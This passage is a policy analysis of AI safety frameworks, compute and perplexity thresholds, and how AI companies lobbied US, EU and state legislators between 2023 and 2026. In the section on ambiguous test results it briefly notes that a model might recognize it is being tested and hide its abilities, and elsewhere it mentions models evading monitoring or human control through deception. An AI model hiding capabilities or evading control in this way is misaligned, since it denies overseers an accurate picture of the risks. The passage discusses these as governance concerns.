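A compute threshold gets weaker as training methods improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. If better methods cut the necessary compute by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take less than 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, below even the European threshold.

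Outsiders long had to guess how far this had gone, because companies kept their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026, McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement, adds that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, states that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

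So if the American order had still been in force with its interim threshold, Anthropic could have released several of the world's strongest models without having to report them. "Most" allows exceptions, and a commenter on the same post, Vladimir Nesov, thought the largest Claude models had probably used more compute. The post's author worried instead that smaller training runs are easier to hide, which is a problem for some proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring the computing clusters large enough to train dangerous models.

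The other weakness of legal thresholds based on training compute is that they don't count the computation a model does when it answers. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a plain answer of 300 tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model reasons for 10,000 tokens first, it uses more than 30 times as many, and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong.

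Developers train models to reason well mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the training process rewards success. This training counts toward the compute thresholds, but it can add a lot of capability for the compute it uses. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that from April 2024 the best score on its index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. The change came at roughly the time that reasoning models appeared and leading companies turned to reinforcement learning, though the timing doesn't prove that these developments caused it. The drafters of all three rules chose their thresholds before most of this happened.

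### Ambiguous test results

Capability tests avoid these problems, but their results are often unclear. In February 2026, after more than two years of working under its own thresholds, Anthropic admitted that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

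Biology was its main example. Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the tests that its staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high, because a model can answer exam questions about pathogens without being much help to someone in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to find out. The results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that developers have stronger models by the time the results are in.

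Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway in such cases. A developer can do this without settling whether its model has crossed the threshold, and it protects the public from that company's model. But Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to adopt safeguards of their own, and an uncertain result was a weak argument for doing so.

Anthropic made this admission when announcing a policy that loosened its commitments, so it had a reason to stress how hard the old ones were to apply. But Anderson-Samways and colleagues had complained about vague thresholds two years earlier, when Anthropic had no such motive. The problem also extends beyond Anthropic and biology. In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for automating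 AI research were becoming harder to measure.

Anthropic had foreseen some of the difficulties in its first RSP. It wrote that nobody could yet establish an upper limit on what a generative model can do. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse them during a test. At higher levels, a model might recognize that it was being tested and hide its abilities. All of these errors make a model look safer than it is, whereas a count of operations doesn't depend on how the model behaves when tested.

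### Compute to select models, tests to decide duties

The usual approach is to use compute to select which models to examine, then use tests to determine what the developer must do about each one. The American order moved toward this approach by pairing a capability-based definition with a temporary compute threshold. The EU went further by combining the Act's compute threshold with the capability-based risk tiers in the code of practice. California's SB 53 also selects developers by compute, at 10²⁶ operations, and requires the largest to describe their capability thresholds.

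This arrangement lets a legislature set a compute threshold in law without knowing how to test models for bioweapons capabilities. It also lets a company revise the tests in its framework without needing a new law.

If the compute threshold catches a harmless model at the first stage, the developer wastes some money on tests. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because the law may never require anyone to examine it. This is a good argument for setting the threshold low and keeping the first round of tests cheap. Anthropic has moved toward that view. IT之家 reports that Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish thought the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed it trained its models more efficiently, although he had no access to the competitors'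 figures.

But lowering the threshold only postpones the problem, because legislators will have to lower it again if methods keep improving. Each reduction also brings more companies with less money under the rules. SB 53's revenue test spares small companies from the heaviest duties more directly than a compute threshold does, but revenue predicts what a model can do even less well than compute.

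### Prediction loss as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that might avoid some of these problems. He wanted the industry to agree on shared limits and to use perplexity as a common metric, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower values mean better predictions. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives the right token a probability of one-quarter every time has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

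On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The proposal is an if-then commitment for a whole industry that uses a prediction score instead of a test for weapons or cyberattacks. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the proposal didn't include a figure for that limit, an organization to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

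Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it reflects better methods as well as more compute. Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's own models, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If much of that acceleration came from efficiency, a compute threshold would have missed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but for this reason thought it much better than compute alone.

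The idea was also older than it seemed in the debate. In 2023, Anthropic gave cross-entropy loss on a test set, which is the logarithm of perplexity, as its example of how to track effective compute. But Anthropic used it to decide when to run the next test, while OpenAI's leaders wanted it to help decide how far a company may go.

Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures, welcomed the attempt to find shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

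A limit on loss misses the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers measure the loss after the first stage of training, when a model has only learned to predict text. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

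Kaplan also argued that a developer could cheat by adjusting its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, at almost no cost. A limit on the first stage would push companies to put more effort into the second, where he saw a greater risk of models learning unintended behavior. Anthropic had thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones had contributed to recent incidents.

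In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) took up another point from Anthropic's reply, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train. This is a problem for nearly any limit, including one on compute, unless the limit also covers research.

Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning also applies to Anthropic's 2023 timer, though less seriously. A company that tracked only loss would have seen no reason to test o1 after testing GPT-4o. The first RSP partly addressed this by requiring Anthropic to test every three months regardless of compute, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. A loss-based limit on development has no equivalent remedy, because waiting three months doesn't show whether a model has passed the limit.

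OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which other companies can't use without seeing it. A common limit would also need a common text that no developer had trained on, and a way to confirm that none had.

Kaplan suggested tracking three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are much closer than loss is to the capability thresholds in the companies' frameworks, and developers would have to measure them with the same kind of tests that Anthropic had found hard to interpret.

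## What developers told legislators about their frameworks

The capability tests that Anthropic found very hard to interpret in 2026 were already central to developers' requests to US legislators in 2023. Before it had its own safety framework, Anthropic wanted the law to require such tests. OpenAI and Microsoft, which had no frameworks either, wanted the government to license the most capable models.

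### Requests for licensing

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Altman made the best-known request, suggesting that the government consider licensing or registration requirements for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities" (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, 2023). Under his proposal, companies would test these models internally and externally before release and publish the results. He also proposed a US or global agency, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023).

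OpenAI had no safety framework when Altman testified, so he told senators how the company had handled GPT-4. He said OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving the model, brought in outside experts to attack it, and let the Alignment Research Center test whether it could act autonomously. His account suggested that the company had been careful with GPT-4, but it didn't explain what the company would have done if the center had found something alarming.

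Meanwhile, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, was asking how to hold AI developers accountable. It received roughly 1,447 written comments (NTIA, 2023). OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) describes the licensing idea in more detail. A developer might need a license to create a model likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe", and might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art safeguards to hold that license. OpenAI also suggested licensing the companies that supply computing power and registering the largest training runs. Its support extended only to future generations of models, not GPT-4.

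Google opposed a "Department of AI" and wanted NIST to advise the existing regulators of industries such as finance and health care, according to a news story that Newsio (2023) reposted. The Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* described the companies' advice to the government as conflicting.

Microsoft sided with OpenAI on licensing. Its May 2023 blueprint called for licensing powerful foundation models, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* In July, Microsoft (2023) promised to support a licensing regime as one of its commitments beyond those it had made to the White House.

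On 12 September 2023, a week before Anthropic published its RSP, Microsoft's vice chair and president, Brad Smith, endorsed a plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for an independent body to issue licenses. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) also proposed "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical systems such as the power grid. Developers would build a shutdown mechanism into these AI systems, operators would test it regularly, and the systems would run only on licensed infrastructure.

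Smith cited the White House commitments and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, general guidelines that Congress had told NIST to develop. He called both a strong foundation but told the senators that the country also needed laws. He suggested that Congress start by requiring federal contractors to attest that they followed standards based on NIST's guidelines.

### Anthropic's proposals before the RSP

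Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), submitted to the NTIA in June, came closest to a safety framework. The company proposed that governments fund research to establish a risk threshold and then require developers to evaluate all models against it. A developer could deploy a model that fell below the threshold after verifying compliance. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were insufficient, the developer would halt deployment, notify regulators and develop better safeguards before going ahead. The proposal was an if-then commitment for the whole industry, made three months before Anthropic published its RSP.

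Anthropic also wanted developers to register large training runs and their safety plans with their national government before starting. It wanted red-teaming by outside testers to become a condition for releasing advanced systems once enough qualified testers were available.

The RSP provides for much less outside scrutiny than this, since its audits come late and it contains almost nothing about informing governments. Some of the difference exists because a company can't set up a government registry by itself, and one that accepts burdensome scrutiny alone gives its competitors an advantage. But Anthropic could have promised to notify the US government without waiting for a law.

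Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified on 25 July 2023, four days after the White House announced the voluntary commitments. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) concentrated on dangers he expected within two to three years, above all in biology. Anthropic had spent six months studying the subject with biosecurity experts. Some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could supply some of that knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models could supply all of it within two or three years.

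Two months later, the RSP used search engines and textbooks as the baseline for measuring the risk of misuse. That baseline more likely came from Anthropic's own biology research than from any government document, since the White House commitments don't include such a baseline.

The testimony also contains the idea behind the RSP's testing schedule. Amodei estimated a model's power by multiplying the number of chips used in training by their speed and by the efficiency of the algorithms, which is roughly what the RSP calls effective compute. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together these rates imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, so a fourfold increase, the RSP's testing interval, would take roughly six to ten months.

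Amodei wanted Congress to require safety tests at regular checkpoints during training and again before release. He noted that some companies were already testing their models under the White House commitments, but a law could cover every developer and require models to pass the tests. The commitments did not make release depend on test results, a condition Anthropic later adopted for its own models in its RSP.

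His written testimony proposed keeping a model off the market until it passed the required tests, which would have much the same effect as licensing, though the testimony does not use the word "license". He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome". He also admitted that the science of testing was in its infancy, but he saw this as a reason to fund research through NIST, which he wanted to oversee the process, and not as a reason to delay legislation.

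### "Frontier AI Regulation"

In July 2023, researchers from several companies, universities and think tanks set out the case for regulation in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Four of them were affiliated with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind and one with Microsoft. None came from Anthropic or Meta, although Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, appears in the acknowledgements. According to the paper, authorship did not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an employer, but OpenAI posted *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) on its own website.

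"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" argued that frontier models were difficult to regulate for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models can spread quickly through theft, open release or imitation. The paper therefore recommended that governments support the development of safety standards, collect information from developers and make sure that developers comply with the standards.

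The proposed standards resemble a safety framework. A developer would test for dangerous capabilities, bring in outside experts and follow a set protocol for deciding whether and how to deploy the model based on the assessed risk. It would repeat the assessment if it learned something important after release.

Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation a first step that was unlikely to be enough. They wrote that developers could pilot safety practices, which might become standards and eventually legal requirements. The idea that a company policy could be a prototype for law therefore had support from staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before Anthropic published its RSP.

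The paper is more cautious about licensing than its reputation might suggest. A license to deploy would work like the approval of a new drug. A license to develop would also cover models that someone might steal before release or that a company used only internally. But the paper supports licenses only for the most dangerous activities and says they might be excessive for the models of 2023. It says governments would first need better standards and tests, and regulators with enough expertise, and would have to keep the rules from entrenching the leading companies.

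OpenAI's June filing to the NTIA shares some wording with the paper. Both justify licensing by comparison with air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, in that order. The two evidently drew on the same draft text.

The drafters of the October 2023 executive order very probably worked from the paper or from a source that the paper also used. One of the paper's examples of a dangerous capability is evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order used almost the same phrase and, like the paper, mentioned non-experts who design and synthesize weapons. The example of deception appeared in this paper by company staff before it appeared in the order, and the White House commitments did not include it.

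The paper also listed highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals. The order left this out of its definition of dangerous models, but OpenAI included persuasion in its Preparedness Framework. The paper's concerns, which OpenAI staff helped write down, are therefore a better guide to the company's framework than the order is.

### The RSP as a prototype

Amodei presented the RSP to governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. He told them such policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He didn't want them to write Anthropic's text directly into law, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly had flaws. He hoped companies would improve on one another's policies while governments turned the best parts into testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight.

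He also explained how Anthropic had written the policy. He had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on it for three months, writing several complete drafts and devising the safety levels, while another founder had spent half their time on it. If those three months ended at publication, the work began around the middle of June, when Anthropic was writing to the NTIA and a month before the White House commitments. Anthropic could have expected the commitments, since its chief executive had been to the White House in May, but it probably had the outline of its policy before it signed them.

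Amodei advised others writing such policies to turn the safeguards into requirements for their product and research teams. He said staff should expect a missed safety deadline to affect whether the company could keep training models and release products on time. He also conceded that the safeguards for ASL-3 would require research breakthroughs. A government that copied the policy would therefore have required something nobody yet knew how to do.

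Anthropic's position on enforcement later moved away from approval before release and toward liability afterward. In July 2023, Amodei wanted the law to keep a model off the market until it passed the required tests. A year later, after ten months of working under its own policy, Anthropic opposed penalties for an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred, in its letter on SB 1047. The two positions are not direct opposites, because Amodei had NIST in mind and the letter concerned a California agency with no experience of frontier models.

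### What the companies told federal agencies in 2024

Aleksander Madry gave senators an early outline of the Preparedness Framework in a statement for the AI Insight Forums, closed meetings that Senate leaders held in late 2023.

In December, NIST (2023) asked the public for advice on evaluating AI capabilities and on red-teaming, two of its tasks under the executive order. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all responded on 2 February 2024, according to a list NIST published. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks by then.

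OpenAI presented the Preparedness Framework to legislators as evidence that it was acting responsibly and as an example of good practice. It mainly asked for help interpreting test results. OpenAI could measure how much GPT-4 improved people's access to information about biological threats, but nobody knew how large an improvement would make an attack significantly more likely. Without knowing that, a developer can't decide where to set a capability threshold.

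Microsoft (2024) relied on its internal Responsible AI Standard and on NIST's guidelines. It had taken much the same approach in its reply to the British government before the Bletchley summit, which used NIST's terms "map", "measure", "manage" and "govern" throughout. Such general guidelines can help a company persuade officials that it has its risks under control, but they don't specify which capabilities should make it hold back a model.

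Microsoft also warned NIST that nobody had proved that the publicly available measures of AI capabilities and risks were valid, and it asked for more detailed guidance and better methods. Five months earlier, Smith had supported licensing highly capable models. Licensing based on test results requires valid tests, so Microsoft was pointing out a serious practical obstacle to its own proposal.

NTIA's next request for comment, with a deadline of 27 March 2024, covered models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI (2024) explained the Preparedness Framework at length and argued that developers of models costing "hundreds of millions of dollars or more" should assess them for catastrophic risk. It said that if the risk was high, developers should put safeguards in place before release, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. OpenAI wanted to spare smaller developers these assessments,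 which could use up much of their training budgets.

OpenAI came to describe the result of its biology experiment more confidently, although the result had not changed. In February it told NIST that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive. Eight weeks later, in March, it told the NTIA that the study had "concluded that it poses no significant marginal risk".

| Date | Company and audience | Framework cited | Request | Use of the framework |
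|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI, Senate | None existed | Licensing or registration above a capability threshold | None |
| June 2023 | OpenAI, NTIA | None existed | Licenses for future models; registration of training runs | None |
| June 2023 | Google, NTIA | None existed | Existing regulators, with advice from NIST | None |
| June 2023 | Anthropic, NTIA | None existed | Compulsory evaluations against a risk threshold | None |
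| July 2023 | Anthropic, Senate | None existed | Tests that models must pass before release | None |
| September 2023 | Microsoft, Senate | None; cited the White House commitments and NIST's guidelines | Licensing by an independent body | None; offered existing commitments as a base for law |
| November 2023 | Anthropic, Bletchley summit | RSP | Testing and auditing regimes | Model for law |
| February 2024 | OpenAI, NIST | Preparedness Framework | Research on interpreting risk tests | Proof of good conduct; example of good practice |
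| February 2024 | Microsoft, NIST | None; cited its internal standard and NIST's guidelines | Detailed guidance and better measurement | None; offered its internal standard as proof of good conduct |
| February 2024 | Google and Meta, NIST | None published yet | Responses on testing and red-teaming | None |
| March 2024 | OpenAI, NTIA | Preparedness Framework | Risk assessments for the costliest models; flexible policy | Proof of good conduct; support for a voluntary approach |

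None of these companies told officials outright that its framework was a reason to delay regulation. OpenAI came closest in March 2024, when it presented its framework as a way to manage uncertain risks while the science developed and said it strongly supported the US AI Safety Institute's "voluntary innovation-friendly and science-first approach".

### OpenAI's silence on licensing

OpenAI's June 2023 filing had a separate section on registration and licensing. The company published its Preparedness Framework that December and did not mention licensing in either of its early 2024 filings.

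The February filing is weak evidence of a change, because NIST had asked about testing methods, not who should be allowed to build a model. Microsoft, which had also supported licensing in 2023 and still had no safety framework, did not include licensing among its three main recommendations to NIST. The March filing is better evidence, because the NTIA was preparing policy and regulatory recommendations for the President and a company that still wanted licenses had a good opportunity to say so.

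By then the executive order's reporting requirement covered much of the registration OpenAI had proposed, though the order did not create licenses. OpenAI may also have thought it was too early for licenses, since it wrote in March that there was not yet enough evidence of catastrophic risk. But its 2023 proposal had always been about future models, and a licensing system would have taken years to build.

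In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and argued that federal agencies should handle the risks it addressed. Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman next appeared before Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow down American AI.

OpenAI's public support for licensing faded after it had a framework, but the order of events does not show that the framework caused the change. Google had opposed a central AI agency a year before it had a framework. Anthropic was still asking governments for compulsory testing and auditing six weeks after publishing its RSP.

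## Whether frameworks were written to forestall or to shape binding rules

OpenAI asked for licensing less after it had a safety framework, and by 2024 Anthropic was also asking legislators for less than it had in 2023. Critics have long suspected that companies wrote frameworks to prevent legislation. The people who developed the idea say they hoped to influence the content of legislation. Or companies may simply have needed some policy for dangerous models until a law arrived.

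A company could publish the same framework for any of these reasons, so the text is weak evidence of its motive. The company's response when a legislator introduces a bill is better evidence.

| Purpose of the framework | Conduct when a bill appears | Conduct when the prospect of a law recedes |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a law | Opposes the bill and offers its framework as a reason to do without it | Does less |
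| Set the law's content | Supports a bill that resembles its framework and tries to amend one that doesn't | Keeps promoting its framework as a model |
| Fill the gap until a law comes | Accepts a bill that is stricter than its framework | Keeps as much of its framework as it can afford alone |

The best test of why a company wrote its framework is how it responds to a bill that requires more than it already does. A law that only matches the framework would require little new from the company and would bind its competitors, so the company might support it whether it wrote the framework to shape the law or to fill the gap left by the lack of one.

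### Doing just enough to avoid a law

The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model how polluting firms can prevent regulation by cleaning up voluntarily before consumers campaign for it. They treat such a campaign as a kind of market entry, because consumers must pay to organize and lobby. Consumers compare that cost with what a law would add to the firms' own efforts, and don't campaign if it would add too little. Businesses usually deter a rival by making a market less attractive to enter, but here the voluntary cleanup that deters consumers also benefits them.

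Suppose, to simplify, that a law would make factories cut their emissions by 60 tons, and that each ton cut is worth $1 million to the people living nearby. Getting the law passed would cost those residents $20 million.

- If the factories do nothing, a campaign leaves the residents 60 − 20 = $40 million better off, so they campaign.
- If the factories cut 40 tons on their own, the law would add only 20 tons. Those are worth exactly what the campaign costs, so the residents have no reason to bother.

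The factories have avoided a third of the cuts. The residents are no worse off than they would have been with the law, since they get $40 million of cleaner air and spend nothing on a campaign. If a campaign cost $5 million, the factories would have to cut 55 tons to prevent it, and if it cost more than $60 million, they could do nothing. The factories therefore cut more voluntarily when the threat of a law is greater.

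Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this on releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that the threat of regulation had increased. Firms reduced their releases in response. This supports the model but doesn't show that firms were trying to avoid a law, because a large conservation group can organize a boycott as well as campaign for a law.

Innes and Sam (2008) list avoiding boycotts among several other reasons for cutting pollution voluntarily. Another is to encourage tighter standards that "raise rivals' costs". This is a less flattering version of the claim that companies wanted to shape the law. Gap-filling also has a counterpart in environmental policy, where some governments offer publicity and technical help to firms that meet environmental goals. Lyon (2000) argued in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*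 that such programs may be weak tools for use when political opposition rules out a tax.

### The dispute of 2023

The argument over AI safety frameworks began within weeks of the first one. In October 2023 Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, published *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, which compared these policies with ISO 31000, a general international standard for managing risk. A nuclear regulator sets a maximum probability for an accident and requires the operator to show that its plant stays below it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no such limit. It described some dangers as "unlikely", which Campos pointed out could mean one in ten or one in a thousand.

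Campos also attacked what he called the white knight clause. ARC Evals had suggested that a company might keep scaling despite serious risks if it believed that less careful competitors were more dangerous, provided it told its board, its employees and the authorities. Anthropic adopted a weaker version. Campos objected that every company thinks of itself as one of the careful ones.

His main fear was political, since he expected companies to push for a weak version of these policies and legislators to accept it because they could not tell the difference and it promised safety without sacrificing progress. He wanted companies to rename the policies "voluntary safety commitments", say openly that governments should not adopt them as law, and publish them together with the rules that governments should adopt instead.

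The defenders mostly agreed that voluntary policies were not enough. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the RSP, wanted governments to impose such policies on every developer, ideally in a stricter form. His post *RSPs are pauses done right* describes a sequence in which companies promise to stop at certain capabilities, governments then turn those promises into binding regulation, and the law eventually blocks developers from scaling the most dangerous models until they understand how the models work. He thought companies would agree to this because the burden would come later. He also thought governments were good at dealing with a minority of companies that ignored a standard most of their industry had accepted.

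Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, also made his support for responsible scaling policies conditional on their helping regulation. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that they would make effective regulation more likely by giving officials information about existing practice and making serious precautions seem legitimate. He "would have significant reservations" if he thought they would make it harder. A commenter replied that the policies supported regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own rules.

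The pollution example assumes that the factories' voluntary cuts don't change the cost of a campaign. Suppose instead that cutting 40 tons proves such cuts are feasible, which lowers the cost of winning the law from $20 million to $10 million. The law would still add 20 tons, so the residents now gain $10 million by campaigning, and the factories' attempt to prevent the law has failed. Campos worried that frameworks would make a law seem less beneficial, while Christiano thought they would make one easier to pass. Both can happen at once, so whether frameworks make a law more likely depends on which effect is larger.

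Christiano has the better record on whether laws would pass at all. California, New York and the EU's code of practice now call for frameworks, and State Senator Scott Wiener used the companies' promises as an argument for his bills. Governor Newsom did not cite the frameworks as a reason for vetoing SB 1047.

Campos more accurately predicted what the laws would contain. SB 53, for example, sets no standard for how safe a model must be. No government has adopted the last part of Hubinger's sequence. The EU code comes nearest to a hard limit, but it lets each company decide whether its own risks are acceptable.

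A commenter on Campos's post argued that this need not matter, because AI's growing importance would keep creating new opportunities to legislate. That prediction has held up fairly well, since California tried again a year after the veto and Illinois added compulsory audits in 2026. But it is less reassuring if dangerous models arrive before the stricter laws, which was the risk Campos had in mind.

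He had also doubted that companies would raise their ambitions over time, and asked for evidence of any industry doing so within five years. Anthropic did develop better filters for dangerous requests to meet its own ASL-3 standard, but its 2026 revision dropped its commitment to pause. That revision also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, which is close to what Campos had recommended in 2023.

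### What Anthropic and Karnofsky say they intended

In its February 2026 retrospective, Anthropic said it had hoped the original RSP would make its own staff treat safeguards as conditions for launching a model. It had also hoped the RSP would prompt other companies to write similar policies, which might in time become industry standards or inform laws. Anthropic counted the state laws and the EU code as successes, and said that encouraging such requirements was "exactly what our RSP had set out to do".

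At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Amodei called the RSP a prototype for regulation. Anthropic therefore did not invent that aim afterward, though companies tend to remember their intentions as matching what later happened.

Holden Karnofsky was more candid about failure in his account, also from February 2026. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 but stressed that he was reporting only his own thinking. He had hoped that legislators would treat the companies' practices as a minimum if political will to reduce AI risk proved strong, and thought those practices might be the best anyone could get if it proved weak. A voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals.

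Karnofsky wanted frameworks to shape the law if legislatures acted and to fill the gap if they didn't. That was a sensible way to plan under uncertainty, but it makes his account hard to test, because almost anything a legislature did would have been consistent with it.

He also drew a lesson that supports the critics' case. In his experience, legislators find it much easier to require what developers already do than what none of them does yet, because legislators care a great deal about not slowing the industry down. He thought no legislature had come close to requiring a pause or any specific, ambitious safeguard. If he is right, companies' existing practices have set the maximum that laws require as well as the minimum, and a company can limit the law by limiting what it does voluntarily, without opposing a bill.

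### Anthropic's call for binding rules

Anthropic's conduct before 2026 fits both of its stated purposes. It sought amendments to SB 1047 and then leaned in favor of the bill. It also supported SB 53, which resembles its own framework. The final version of neither bill required much that Anthropic strongly opposed.

On 10 June 2026 Amodei asked for considerably more, proposing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models be regulated as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to secure their model weights and report incidents promptly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government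 should block dangerous AI* (2026) highlighted his statement that existing transparency laws were not enough.

Amodei explained why Anthropic had not pressed for this earlier. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He cited the RSP as a warning. If a company sets itself rigid requirements for future models, he thought, the ones that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95 percent of its compliance effort.

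This is a good argument, but he made a different one at the time. In July 2023 he had told senators that immature testing was no reason to delay compulsory tests. Anthropic's position moved from compulsory tests to transparency and back again, and the essay describes only the move back to compulsory tests.

The essay is still the best evidence that Anthropic did not want its framework to replace a law. Four months after giving up its promise to pause alone, the company was asking for the government to have the power to stop any developer, including Anthropic. These positions are consistent, because a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. Such a law could also raise rivals' costs, since Anthropic has more experience with testing than most of them. The essay cannot show how much this advantage influenced Anthropic's position.

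### The leaked draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

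The draft was narrower than the essay. It left automated research out of the grounds for blocking a model, and it replaced "unacceptable" risks with imminent ones. The second change is probably more important. Anthropic's tests for biological risk had already given ambiguous results, and under the RSP the company responded to such doubts by adding safeguards. Under the draft, the government could not have acted on the same doubts, because officials would have had to show that the danger was imminent.

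In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and warned that the draft could forestall stronger rules later. He also thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. This is plausible because the Trump administration had made Anthropic suspend access to one of its models without any such statute, and a law that lists the permitted grounds for blocking a model can exclude all others.

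Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that congressional offices had asked to see the company's proposals as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it will settle for. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said after the protests that it would revise the draft.

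The draft is good evidence that Anthropic was trying to shape a federal law, but the reasons for its narrow terms have to be inferred. Hashim attributed them to business interests. Anthropic may equally have been guessing what a Republican Congress would pass. It also had a particular reason to want limits on the government's power, because it had just experienced that power, and Amodei's essay had asked for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

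### OpenAI and federal preemption

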